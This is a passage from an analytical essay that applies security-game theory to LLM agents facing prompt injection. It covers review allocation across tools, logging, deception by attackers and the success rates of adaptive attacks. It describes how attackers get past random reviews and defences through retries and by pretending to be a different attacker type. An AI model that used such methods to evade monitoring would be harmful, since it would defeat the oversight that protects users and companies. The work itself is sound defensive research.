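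Other strict designs also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *APPA* tracks where data came from and lets an agent recover after a refusal. None of 720 attacks succeeded against it, and it completed 64% to 77% of tasks. Permissive versions completed 90% to 93%, but 30% to 40% of attacks succeeded. In *SPA* (2026), only four of 949 attacks (0.4%) succeeded against an agent that plans first. Adding a strict rule against using untrusted data in sensitive arguments stopped those four, but cut completed tasks from 53% to 29%.

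Separation also leaves some attacks possible inside the program. If the user asks the assistant to pay the invoices in the inbox, the program has to take amounts and account numbers from emails, and an attacker can send a false invoice. CaMeL can enforce extra rules about where data may go, but Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without them. Such payments would still need a limit or a review.

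### Logs and the speed of repair

Filters, sandboxes and separation act before or during a call. A log is useful only afterwards, but it can still influence an attacker, because access is worth less if the company soon discovers and ends it.

Majumdar and Chavan model this as a race in which an attacker searches for a weakness while the defender tries to find and fix it first. If the attacker wins, they gain v per day until the defender repairs the damage. The defender finds weaknesses at a rate of m per day and ends a successful attack at a rate of μ per day, so the attacker keeps access for an average of 1/μ days. Logs mainly raise μ, because the defender has to notice an attack before ending it. They can also raise m if they show failed attempts that point to a weakness.

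The attacker chooses an amount of effort a. Each unit costs c (no longer the coverage) and adds r to the attacker's daily rate of finding the weakness. The attacker therefore wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m) and can expect

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca.

For a very small effort, the chance of winning is about ra/m, so the expected payoff is about a × (vr/(μm) − c). Each further unit of effort raises the chance by less than the one before. If the first bit of effort doesn't pay, no larger amount will, and the attacker stays away. This happens when

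m × μ ≥ vr/c.

The right-hand side is high when access is valuable, searching is productive and effort takes few resources. If the defender falls short of it, an attacker who chooses the best level of effort succeeds with probability 1 − √(mμ/(vr/c)).

Suppose vr/c is 2 and the company finds weaknesses at a rate of 0.5 per day, or one every two days on average.

| Repair rate per day (μ) | Average time to end an attack | Probability of a successful attack |
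|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 0.50 |
| 2 | 12 hours | 0.29 |
| 4 | 6 hours | 0 |

Faster repair shortens attacks and makes them less likely, because the attacker has less to gain and so searches less. Doubling the rate of discovery would lower the chance of an attack as much as doubling the rate of repair.

Cline's case shows how much the two rates can differ. The unauthorised release stayed up for about eight hours, a repair rate of 3 per day. But the weakness in the issue-sorting agent had existed for 50 days when Cline removed the agent, a discovery rate of about 0.02 per day. With vr/c still at 2, those rates would give an attacker a 0.83 chance of success. One incident is not enough to estimate a rate, but the calculation shows why quick repair couldn't make up for slow discovery.

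A defender may reasonably decide not to pay for full deterrence. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, attacks are cheap and the attacker succeeds 58% of the time, whether the company can invest in both discovery and repair or only in discovery. But being able to invest in both reduces the harm from attacks, because the expected time under attack is 0.25 days instead of 0.58, taking their unit of time as a day.

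The model makes strong assumptions. The attacker knows both of the defender's rates and puts in all the effort in advance. The daily chance of discovery or repair stays the same however long the weakness or the attack has lasted, and a repair is always complete. Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured vr/c for attackers of LLM agents.

A company also needs a log it can trust, because an attacker with access to the command line might delete the records of the attack. Yuan and colleagues' filter signs each record and includes in it a digital fingerprint of the previous one. If someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. This reveals the tampering, but not what the original entry contained.

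### Damage that repair can't undo

The most important assumption for an agent is that the attacker's gain builds up day by day. This fits an attacker who quietly reads incoming mail or uses the company's computers, but not one who sends a single payment or copies a mailbox in a few seconds.

If the attacker gets the whole gain G at once, G replaces v/μ in the formula, and the condition for deterrence becomes m ≥ Gr/c, which doesn't depend on the repair rate. If Gr/c is 2 and the discovery rate is 0.5, the attacker succeeds half the time, no matter how fast the company responds. Majumdar and Chavan similarly point out that learning from incidents can prevent a repeat but doesn't undo the initial harm.

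How useful a log is therefore depends on what the tool can do. The company can restore a changed file from a backup, and a bank may be able to recall a transfer if it hears quickly enough. But a cryptocurrency payment is usually final, and a leak is permanent.

Anthropic used a similar distinction to grade harm in Claude Code sessions. Overwriting a temporary file scores 0 on its scale, deleting rows from a working database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

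A company can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. Suppose the assistant's payments wait a day before leaving the account, and staff take a day on average to notice a fraudulent one in the log. If the chance of noticing is constant over time, as in the model, they will stop 63% of fraudulent payments, or 86% if they take half a day on average. Checking the log then works as an inspection, because staff can still stop the payment, and at 86% an attack on payments is no longer worthwhile in the four-tool game. Suppliers can usually wait a day for their money, but delaying every email by a day would make the assistant nearly useless for correspondence.

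The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking a person to confirm irreversible actions. The game supports this as long as the company can undo the other actions. Suppose the assistant's command line runs on a machine with no network access, which the company restores from a clean copy every night. If these measures bring the value of an attack there below 2.80, the staff can stop reviewing commands. They would then check 60% of payments and 40% of emails, and the attacker's best payoff would fall from 3.33 to 2.80.

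## What attacker and defender can learn about each other

Most of the allocations so far are based on the assumptions that the attacker knows how often the company reviews each tool and that the company knows what the attacker wants. These assumptions are more plausible at an airport, where a terrorist can watch checkpoints for weeks and the police have intelligence reports. People who attack an LLM agent may never see a review, and the company may never find out who they are.

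### What an outsider can see

Some attackers know the monitoring rule, for example that the harness holds five payments in nine for review. Others see only individual outcomes, such as whether one payment went through, and have to estimate the rule from those. Still others see nothing before they attack.

If a company kept its open-source agent's review probabilities in a public repository, as Cline did with its agent's configuration, an attacker could read the probabilities but not the individual random draws.

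An outsider can open an account with a hosted product and watch how the agent treats their own requests. *Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes such an attacker, who can study a public agent's behaviour in private but can't see its internal settings or what it does for other users. Someone who saw the outcomes of about 95 payments could estimate a review rate of 5/9 to within ten percentage points. But this would be only the product's standard rate, because an outsider's account reveals nothing about any reviewers a company adds itself.

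Outsiders can learn very little about a private deployment. An attacker who tries to make the agent send money learns whether it arrived, but if it didn't, they can't easily tell whether a reviewer, a filter or the model stopped the payment. The main exception is an insider, such as a former employee who remembers the monitoring rule.

Rong and colleagues show that automated attackers can also adjust to visible signs of auditing. A company often won't know how much its attackers have seen, so it would help if one allocation were best regardless of what they had seen.

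### When it doesn't matter whether the attacker is watching

In the zero-sum version of the four-tool game, the equilibrium coverages limit the attacker's average payoff to 3.33, whatever the attacker knows.

Korzhyk and colleagues prove a related result for games in which the two sides value outcomes differently. They compare the Stackelberg game with one in which both sides choose at the same time. The second game is usually solved by finding a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. The defender's best commitment is also a Nash strategy if the attacker attacks only one target and if an inspector who can cover a group of targets can also cover just some of them.

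The proof needs the condition on groups because it involves reducing the coverage of particular targets, which is possible only if an inspector can drop one target and keep the others. Suppose the company's best commitment left the attacker with a higher payoff than necessary. The company could switch to an allocation that minimises the attacker's best payoff, then reduce coverage of the targets the attacker originally preferred until the attacker only just preferred them again. Those targets would still have more coverage than before, so the company would be better off, and the original commitment can't have been the best one.

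Dog teams at Los Angeles airport meet the condition because each covers one terminal at a time, but air marshals don't because they fly round trips. A marshal could in principle fly one leg as an ordinary passenger, but would then have to let a hijacking on that leg go ahead, and the hijackers would have to believe this in advance.

Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which the defender does worse when the attacker can't see the coverage. A single inspector watches either targets A and B together or C and D together. The attacker is interested only in A and B, and the defender doesn't mind an attack on A but badly wants to avoid one on B. If the attacker can see the coverage, the defender watches A and B only half the time, because watching them more would make B the better target for the attacker. If the attacker can't see it, the defender has no reason to limit coverage of A and B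 and watches them all the time. The attacker then chooses B, and the defender's payoff is −2 instead of 9.5.

Such cases seem to be rare. The researchers generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. With a single attack, the best commitment failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, and in none once the inspectors had enough different groups to choose from.

The four-tool assistant meets the condition because a reviewer can check any single call. It would not meet the condition if, for example, the company had a sandbox that could only restrict the command line and the file tools together.

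The result applies to the allocation, but the company's losses can still depend on what the attacker sees. In the earlier mailbox example, where a leak harms the company far more than it benefits the attacker, the best coverages are the same whether or not the attacker sees them. If the attacker sees them and breaks ties in the company's favour, the company loses 3.56 on average. If the attacker doesn't see them, the company loses 5.22 on average in the Nash equilibrium, where the attacker chooses the command line 15 times in 23, payments 6 times and email twice.

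That second attacker is also somewhat artificial. To play a Nash strategy, an attacker must know what every outcome is worth to the company, while an attacker who can see the coverage needs to know only their own payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues consider the first assumption much harder to justify. They also leave open whether a defender should play a Nash strategy when the attacker can't see the coverage. They claim that planning for an attacker who can see it is still reasonable if the attacker turns out not to. This also holds when the defender knows only the probability that the attacker can see the coverage.

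### One attacker, two targets

The result can fail if one attacker hits two targets at once, such as when an injection tells an assistant to forward the mail and send a payment. Korzhyk and colleagues show why with an example in which a defender can inspect one of three targets and the attacker hits two.

| | Sensitive target | Each of two ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's loss without an inspection | 11 | 3 |
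| Defender's loss with an inspection | 10 | 0 |
| Attacker's gain without an inspection | 3 | 2 |
| Attacker's gain with an inspection | 1 | 0 |

Once an attack on the sensitive target is under way, inspecting that target saves the defender only 1. Inspections there are useful mainly because they can lead the attacker to go elsewhere, which they can't do if the attacker doesn't know about them.

A defender who expects to be watched therefore inspects the sensitive target two-thirds of the time and each of the others one-sixth. A defender who expects not to be watched ignores the sensitive target and divides the inspections between the other two. The defender's average losses are as follows, if an attacker who can't see the coverage hits the sensitive target and one other:

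| Defender's plan | Attacker sees the coverage | Attacker doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Expect to be watched | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| Expect not to be watched | 12.5 | 12.5 |

In this example the defender does better to assume it is being watched, because it loses only 0.3 if that is wrong, compared with 7.5 if it wrongly assumes it is not. Other payoffs could make the decision closer. In the random games, the best commitment was often not a Nash strategy when the attacker could hit two or three targets.

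### Getting the attacker to notice

If inspections work by steering attackers elsewhere, the defender should want attackers to know about them. ARMOR appeared on local television and in *Newsweek*, and Taylor and colleagues argue that the publicity didn't weaken it, because the model was already designed for attackers who could observe the schedule. Experts counted ARMOR's visibility as an advantage.

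A company could publish its review rates to deter attackers, but attackers would have to believe them. The company could save a lot of staff time by announcing that it reviews 40% of emails while reviewing only 10%. Attackers know this, and may ignore the figure if they can't check it. Publishing the harness's code would help, although it wouldn't show whether the reviewers were paying attention.

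Even an attacker who believes the announcement may not respond as planned. *Pure or Unstable* proves that in almost every game with randomly chosen payoffs, the leader's best commitment is either a fixed action or an unstable random strategy. A strategy is unstable if the follower has another equally good reply that is worse for the leader. When the leader's payoffs come from a wide range, the best commitment is rarely both random and only slightly harmed by that other reply. Zero-sum games are an exception, because replies that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader.

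The theorem covers almost every game in which each combination of actions has its own payoffs. In security games, payoffs depend only on the target and whether someone is inspecting it, so the theorem's exceptions could include all of them. The mailbox example still has the same weakness, because the attacker is indifferent between attacking the command line and attacking email, which would do far more damage.

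The small reduction in command-line coverage described earlier, from 11% to 10%, works on an attacker who has read the rule. An attacker who has to estimate the coverage from individual outcomes would need to see roughly 3,500 commands to measure a 10% rate to within one percentage point. This attacker is unlikely to observe that many, and so may well choose email.

*Pure or Unstable* recommends that leaders plan for followers who make small mistakes, but notes that existing methods don't scale to large games. In the four-tool game, a bigger nudge is enough. Suppose the company stops reviewing commands and checks 60% of payments and 40% of emails. An attack on the command line is now worth 4 to the attacker, compared with 2.80 for payments or email. The company loses 4 instead of 3.60 with the small nudge, but the attacker prefers the command line by 1.20 instead of 0.07. To choose email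 by mistake, the attacker would have to think the company reviews fewer than a quarter of emails. If the attacker chose payments by mistake, the company would lose 4, the same as before.

### How people guess at what they can't see

*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) describes experiments on how knowledge of the guards affects people's choice of target. Students at the University of Southern California played a game in which three pirates guarded eight doors, one for each terminal at Los Angeles airport. The students could see what each door was worth to both sides. Before choosing a door to rob, they either saw where the pirates had stood in 5 or 20 earlier rounds, were told the exact probability that each door was guarded, or learned nothing about the pirates' positions. They started with $8 and won or lost 15 cents a point. Across all the experiments,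 218 people played 2,960 games.

ARMOR's method assumes an attacker who knows the probabilities and makes the best choice. According to Taylor and colleagues, its schedules did better than uniform ones however much the students had seen. But Pita and colleagues found that they could improve on it by assuming two human weaknesses. People may settle for a target that is nearly the best. They also tend to start by assuming that all possibilities are equally likely, and they give up this assumption only slowly as evidence comes in. If the true probability of an event is x and there are m possibilities, the model assumes that people believe

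α × (1/m) + (1 − α) × x.

The weight α is 1 for someone who has seen nothing and 0 for someone who fully trusts the evidence.

When the students hadn't observed the guards, the new method did significantly better than ARMOR's in all three games that weren't zero-sum. It placed most of the guards at the few doors that students would choose if they believed the guards were spread evenly, and the students did choose those doors. Even when the students knew the exact probabilities, the pirates in one game lost an average of only 0.33 points with a version of the new method that kept α at 0.37, compared with 2.19 with ARMOR's method. But in another game, ARMOR's method was significantly better than all the others when the students had full information.

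A company could try the same thing. Suppose the attacker in the zero-sum four-tool game estimates each tool's coverage as the average of its true coverage and 25%. If the company reviews 74% of payments and 26% of emails, this attacker still thinks payments are the best target, but an attack there is actually worth 1.12. An attacker who knows the true coverages would choose the command line and get 4. Compared with the equilibrium's 3.33, the company gains 2.21 if it is right about the attacker and loses 0.67 if the attacker knows the true coverages.

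Evidence from students is a weak basis for relying on this, however, because an attacker may use software to choose targets, and nobody has shown that such software starts from the same assumption people do.

Riders in the fare trial on the Los Angeles Metro also had too little time to learn the schedule, so Delle Fave and colleagues describe the trial as a test of a maximin strategy, which in their zero-sum game is also the Stackelberg strategy. The higher number of captures is evidence that this strategy allocates officers well when it isn't known how riders will respond, but not that riders respond to a commitment as the Stackelberg model predicts.

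### Learning what attackers want

The company's own ignorance is harder to overcome. *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2018) points out that an algorithm for computing the best strategy can only be as good as the description of the game it receives, and proposes learning from attacks instead.

If a single attacker always wants the same things, the company can learn what they are by varying its coverage and watching when the attacker changes target. Suppose attacks move from payments to email once the staff review more than a third of payments. The company then knows that attacking a payment at one-third coverage is worth the same to the attacker as attacking an unreviewed email. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (2014) gives a method that uses such observations to find a nearly optimal allocation without any prior information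 about the attacker. The number of attacks it needs grows only moderately with the size of the game.

A company's attackers probably differ from one another. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) allows a different attacker in every round. The company has a list of possible types, such as a thief who wants money, a spy who wants mail and someone who wants free computing power. It knows what each type values but not which type will come next, and the order may be the worst possible one for the company. Each attacker sees the current coverages and picks the best target.

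One measure of a learning method is its regret, the difference between its total loss and that of the best single allocation in hindsight. Suppose the company loses 400 over 100 attacks while changing its allocations, and would have lost 340 against the same attackers with the best fixed allocation. Its regret is 60, or 0.6 per attack. The 340 accounts for the other targets those attackers might have chosen under the fixed allocation. A method has "no regret" if its average regret per attack falls towards zero over time.

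There are infinitely many possible allocations, and a tiny change in coverage can send an attacker to a different target, so the company's result can jump. Balcan and colleagues deal with this in three steps:

1. Divide the allocations into regions. Within a region, each type of attacker always chooses the same target.
2. Keep only the corners of the regions. The company's total result changes in a straight line within each region, so some corner, or a point very close to it, is as good as anything inside.
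3. Give every corner a weight and draw one at random for each round. After the attack, work out how every corner would have done against that type of attacker, and raise the weights of those that would have done well.

The last step requires the company to know which type of attacker struck. If the company sees only which target was attacked, it has to infer how common each type is. To do this, the method divides time into blocks and uses a few randomly chosen rounds in each block to try allocations that different types respond to differently. Each block needs only as many of these experiments as there are types.

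### How many attacks it takes

For T attacks, n targets and k types, Balcan and colleagues prove that the total regret grows no faster than

√(T n² k log(nk))

if the company learns each attacker's type, and no faster than

T^(2/3) n k (log(nk))^(1/3)

if it sees only the target. Both formulas leave out a constant factor, and they measure payoffs on a scale from −1 to 1. The table takes the constant to be 1 and shows the average regret per attack for the assistant's four tools and three types of attacker.

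| Attacks | Company learns the attacker's type | Company sees only the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 12,000 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

An average regret of 0.10 is 5% of the range of payoffs. A company that suffered one attack a day and always identified the attacker's type would need about 33 years to be sure of regret that low. If it saw only the targets, it would need about 4.3 million attacks, or nearly 120 years at 100 attacks a day. These guarantees cover the worst possible sequence of attackers, and learning would probably go much faster against ordinary attackers. But a company with a few dozen known attacks can't rely on the guarantees.

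The list of attacker types matters even more. Balcan and colleagues also prove that if attackers can be of any type, some sequence of them keeps the company's average regret at 0.5 or more, no matter how long the company has been learning, and even if it always finds out each attacker's type after the attack. Attacks on LLM agents have a short history, so any list of what attackers might want is likely to have gaps.

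Some of the calculations also take exponential time, which would be a problem for a company with hundreds of tools. Attackers need time to notice each new allocation before they can respond to it. One version of the method for known types helps by keeping each allocation for a long stretch, on the order of √T rounds.

### Attacks that nobody records

The method assumes the company notices attacks wherever it is monitoring. In practice, the company learns of an attack only if a reviewer or filter recognises it or somebody notices the damage later.

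A defender's record of attacks is biased towards the tools that reviewers already check, because it includes only the attacks they find. Suppose attackers target payments and the command line 90 times each. If staff review 5/9 of payments and 1/9 of commands, and recognise every attack they see, they will find 50 attacks on payments and 10 on the command line. A company that mistook those counts for the total number of attacks would move reviews from the command line to payments and find even fewer attacks on the command line the next time.

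The company can correct the counts by dividing them by the coverage, which gives 90 for both. If reviewers miss some attacks, it must also divide by the detection rate, which it can measure with planted requests. But the calendar has no coverage in the equilibrium, so the company will find no attacks there and will have no count to correct. It would have to review a few calls to every tool just to learn about them.

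Damage discovered later fills some of the gaps, but unevenly. An accountant will probably notice a missing payment, while a copied mailbox may never be noticed, so the company could easily conclude that attackers mostly want money.

Balcan and colleagues' method for unknown attacker types needs less information than most earlier methods, because it only has to check one chosen target at a time. A company could imitate this by picking one tool for a day and checking everything the agent does with it. It would still miss any attack its reviewers can't recognise.

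The game may also change before the company has learned much. A new model may resist injections that worked on the old one, and a new tool adds a target. Products change their review rules within months, as Claude Code did. Companies that update their models and connect new tools every few weeks have even less time to learn. Low regret is also less useful then, because regret is measured against the best fixed allocation, and the best one for a whole year may have been poor in every month.

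### Attackers who pretend

An attacker who knows that the company is learning can try to mislead it. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies followers who consistently behave as if they had another type's payoffs, so that the leader learns the best strategy against that type instead of the actual follower. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) examines which false payoffs benefit the follower most, out of all those the leader could be led to believe.

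In the mailbox example, suppose the attacker acts as if the employee's mail were worth 30 instead of 6. The company fears a leak most, so its best plan against such an attacker is to review 73% of emails and 27% of payments. Payments are then slightly more attractive than email, even to someone who values the mail at 30. The attacker can therefore target payments without revealing the pretense. It gets about 6.7, twice what it would get by behaving honestly, and the company loses about 7.3 instead of 3.6.

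An attacker who pretends to want the mail has to give something up, because while the company is still learning, they must go after the mail whenever someone who really wanted it that much would. The pretense also works only because the company and the attacker value the mail differently. In a zero-sum game, the company's best plan against any type leaves it at least as well off as its maximin strategy, and the attacker gains only what the company loses. A thief who wants only money therefore can't gain by imitating another type consistently. They would have to pretend for a while and then suddenly change target.

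The company can't detect this kind of deception by measuring its regret. Regret is the gap between the company's result and what a fixed allocation would have achieved against the attacker types the company observed. Because the company observed the false type, it could have almost no regret and still be guarding the wrong tool.

Attackers can mislead a learner without planning to imitate anyone. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticises earlier models for learning from past attacks without accounting for how attackers adapt to their own successes and failures. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) consider attackers who accept a worse result now to get a better one later. They treat the problem as trial-and-error learning in which some of the feedback may be misleading.

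A company can discourage such attackers by learning slowly. If it changes its allocation only after months of consistent evidence, an attacker has to give up months of profitable attacks before benefiting from the deception. But a company whose agent gets new tools every few weeks has to learn faster. Until it has better evidence, it may do better to plan around its own losses, which an attacker can't fake.

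## The cost of being caught and the effect of repeated attempts

Misleading a learning defender takes many attacks, but the security game, as Kim and colleagues define it, allows only one. It also assumes that the attacker always picks the best target and, in the four-tool example, loses 2 if caught. These assumptions fit a terrorist at an airport better than someone who sends injections to an LLM agent.

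### Attackers who make mistakes

The assumption of perfect choice is the easiest to relax. In a quantal response model, the attacker picks better targets more often, but not always the best one. If U₁ to Uₙ are the attacker's expected payoffs from the n targets, the probability of an attack on target i is

qᵢ = e^(λUᵢ) / (e^(λU₁) + … + e^(λUₙ)).

The parameter λ measures how rational the attacker is. At λ = 0 the attacker picks a target at random, and as λ grows it comes closer to always picking the best one. Under this formula, the attacker is less likely to make a mistake the more it would lose by making it.

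Suppose the company divides its reviews in proportion to each tool's value, so that attacks on the four tools are worth 4.29, 3.71, 2.86 and 0.86. The table shows how often attackers with different values of λ would choose each tool.

| λ | Payments | Email | Command line | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 31% | 20% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 27% | 8% | under 1% |
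| 4 | 90% | 9% | under 1% | under 1% |

PROTECT, the Coast Guard's scheduling program in Boston, was the first deployed security game to use this model, as far as its developers knew. An and colleagues found that with Boston's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 0.5 chose almost at random, while one with λ = 4 nearly always chose the same target. Coast Guard experts on terrorist behaviour advised using a broad range, so the researchers treated values from 0.5 to 4 as plausible. They computed patrol plans for several values of λ and tested each plan against attackers from across that range. The plan for λ = 1.5 had the best average result, so PROTECT used it. No data on real attackers went into the choice, and An and colleagues describe selecting λ as a complex issue for future work.

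In the simulations, the plan for λ = 1.5 did better than the plan for a perfectly rational attacker throughout the range. The simulated attackers all followed the quantal response formula, which favoured the plan built on that formula. Against a perfectly rational attacker, the λ = 1.5 plan can't do better, because the game is zero-sum and the plan for a rational attacker already has the best guarantee.

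An and colleagues also let the coverage of each target differ from the plan by up to 10 or 20 percentage points, as might happen if a patrol crew were called away. The plan for a rational attacker lost more of its effectiveness, because it leaves several targets equally attractive and a shortfall at any of them gives the attacker a better option. The four-tool solution has the same weakness. If a reviewer is off sick and the coverage of payments drops by ten percentage points, an attack on payments is worth 4.53 instead of 3.33.

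Otherwise, planning for λ = 1.5 would make little difference to what the company does. The best coverages change by at most about 1.5 percentage points, and the attacker's average payoff falls from 3.31 to 3.30.

### Attackers who don't choose like people

PROTECT's developers adopted quantal response because it had predicted the choices of human subjects well in experiments. A program that attacks agents may make different kinds of mistakes. It can test thousands of variants on its own copy of an agent and measure which ones work, so it guesses less, and its mistakes are more likely to come from differences between the copy and the real system. If the copy wrongly shows no reviewers on payments, the program will attack payments every time, whereas quantal response would predict errors spread over all the tools. An attacking program built on a language model might still share some human habits,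 and a company with enough recorded attacks could check by fitting λ to them.

Untargeted injections fit the formula even less well. In the July 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic points out that one text planted in a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, even if the attacker never chose a particular user or system. Such an attacker can't respond to one company's review rates. But they presumably want money or data and will ask for what most agents can deliver, so their choice of tool isn't random either. No setting of λ describes an attacker who cares a lot about a tool's value but doesn't know its coverage.

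Against such an attacker, the company would do better to respond to the attacks it expects. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of untargeted injections ask for a payment and 20% ask for email, and that an attacker who is caught still loses 2. If the company reviews every payment and no email, these attackers get an average of −0.40, compared with 3.33 under the equilibrium. A targeted attacker would go for email and get 6. Reviewing only payments is therefore better than the equilibrium rule as long as fewer than 58% of attacks are targeted.

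### What a failed attack costs

An attacker caught with a bomb at an airport checkpoint probably faces years in prison and, once in custody, can't try the next terminal. A game with one attack and a large penalty describes this attacker's situation fairly well.

A fare dodger on the Los Angeles Metro risked a citation, but getting one didn't stop anyone from riding without a ticket again the next day.

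An injection attacker who is caught often loses only a message. The test attack on Bunq's assistant used a €0.02 transfer, so a hundred attempts would have cost €2. Anyone with a free GitHub account could have opened issues for Cline's agent to read. But some attackers have more to lose. Opening a second bank account usually requires an identity check, and an employee who plants an injection may lose their job. A skilled attacker with a method that works on many systems may not want to reveal it through a failed attempt.

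Anthropic notes that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. But detection harms the attacker only if the company responds. If a reviewer refuses a suspicious payment but tells nobody, the attacker can send the same injection again.

### The example with free retries

Suppose the attacker loses nothing when caught (P = 0), can try several times, can switch tools between attempts, and stops after the first success. Assume also that reviewers recognise every attack they see, and that the harness makes a new random draw for each call to decide whether to review it.

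If the attacker makes only one attempt, the solution changes little from the original. An attack on a tool with coverage c is now worth R(1 − c), and the best coverages are 61% for payments, 35% for email and 3% for the command line. These limit the attacker's expected payoff to 3.87, up from 3.33.

With two attempts, the attacker can try payments and then, if a reviewer stops that, email. Let c be the coverage of payments. The budget is 1, so email's coverage is at most 1 − c, and an email gets past the reviewers with probability at least c. The attacker therefore gets at least

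10(1 − c) + c × 6c = 10 − 10c + 6c².

This expression has its minimum, 5.83, at c = 5/6. The company can limit the attacker to that value by reviewing five in six payments and one in six emails, because no other pair of attempts gives the attacker more at those review rates.

With three attempts, the attacker can try payments twice and then email. At least one of the payments goes through with probability 1 − c². With probability c² reviewers stop both, and the email then succeeds with probability at least c. This plan is worth at least

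10(1 − c²) + 6c³.

Subtracting 6 leaves 4 − 10c² + 6c³, which factors into (1 − c)(4 + 4c − 6c²). The second factor is at least 2 for every c from 0 to 1, so the product is positive except at c = 1, where it is zero. The attacker can therefore get at least 6 whatever the company does, and more than 6 if the company leaves any payments unreviewed.

Reviewing every payment and nothing else achieves the 6, because the attacker gives up on payments and succeeds with one malicious email. This rule remains the best when the attacker has more than three attempts, since the extra attempts don't help against it and the attacker can always ignore them against any other rule.

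| Rule | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for one attempt | 3.87 | 6.24 | 7.70 | 9.93 |
| Best for two attempts | 5.00 | 5.83 | 6.53 | 9.03 |
| Every payment, nothing else | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

When an attacker can retry without penalty, random checks only delay the attack. A 61% chance of review stops a single payment more often than not, but the chance that it stops ten in a row is under 1%. The balanced random rule therefore lets a patient attacker gain nearly everything, and reviewing only payments goes from a poor rule to the best available.

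The outcome then depends on which tools the company can review completely. If payments made up 5% of the assistant's calls and emails 20%, staff who can review a quarter of all calls could check every payment and email, leaving the attacker with the command line, worth 4. Hard limits also work well against repeated attempts, because a bank that refuses large payments will refuse them every time.

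Human reviewers are less effective against repeated attempts. If they recognise each attack with an independent probability of 60%, an attacker facing the payments-only rule can try two payments before falling back on email, for a payoff of 8.56. With ten attempts, the payoff rises to 9.96. No allocation of such reviewers would stop an attacker who could keep trying without penalty.

The result depends heavily on the attacker stopping after one success. If the attacker gains from every success, each attempt is a separate game and the one-attempt rule is best for all of them. Over ten attempts, that rule would limit the attacker's total gain to 38.7, compared with 60 for reviewing only payments and 100 for no reviews. Stealing a mailbox fits the single-success case, since a second copy of the same mail adds little. Small fraudulent payments fit the repeated-gain case, at least until they reach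 a daily limit. Random checks are therefore still useful against repeated losses, even where they can't prevent a single disastrous one.

### What persistence achieves against current models

Attackers also have to get past the agent's own model, and often automatic filters, before a reviewer sees anything. Researchers have measured how well these defenses work against attackers who can adapt.

Add-on defences have performed poorly in tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that work by rewording the model's instructions let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of adaptive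 ones. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, rather than how much computing that would take.

An attacker with fewer resources did about as well a year later. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker at most ten rounds of feedback on each page. The attacker knew how the defence worked but couldn't see inside the model. The attacks succeeded on average 91.87% of the time across ten defence setups for agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99% across eleven for agents that also read the page's code. An attack counted as a success only if the agent completed the harmful action before the defence raised an alarm. The feedback could include the defence's explanation of its decision, which a company could withhold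 from outsiders.

In a public competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants attempted about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. When the organisers reran a selection of the attacks, the success rate approached 100% within ten queries for most models.

The models in the next large competition resisted attacks better, though none was immune. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attack generally had to cause the intended harm and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prize pool was $40,000, or less than $5 for each success.

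For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. Only 0.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants eventually found a working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. They could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

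Anthropic's July system card gives the chance of success by number of attempts, using 1,130 attacks from a follow-up to that competition. The last column shows what the chance of success would be after 15 attempts if each were independent and had the one-attempt success rate.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
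| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Retrying helps the attacker a lot, but less than it would if attempts were independent. Some tasks seem much easier to attack than others. In a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, an adaptive attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. About 0.5% of the attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, all in one scenario.

An attacker who keeps retrying will eventually get past random reviews, but may never get past a model's resistance, because some tasks may withstand every attack they have. This helps the company if its own tasks are among the resistant ones, which it can find out only by testing them.

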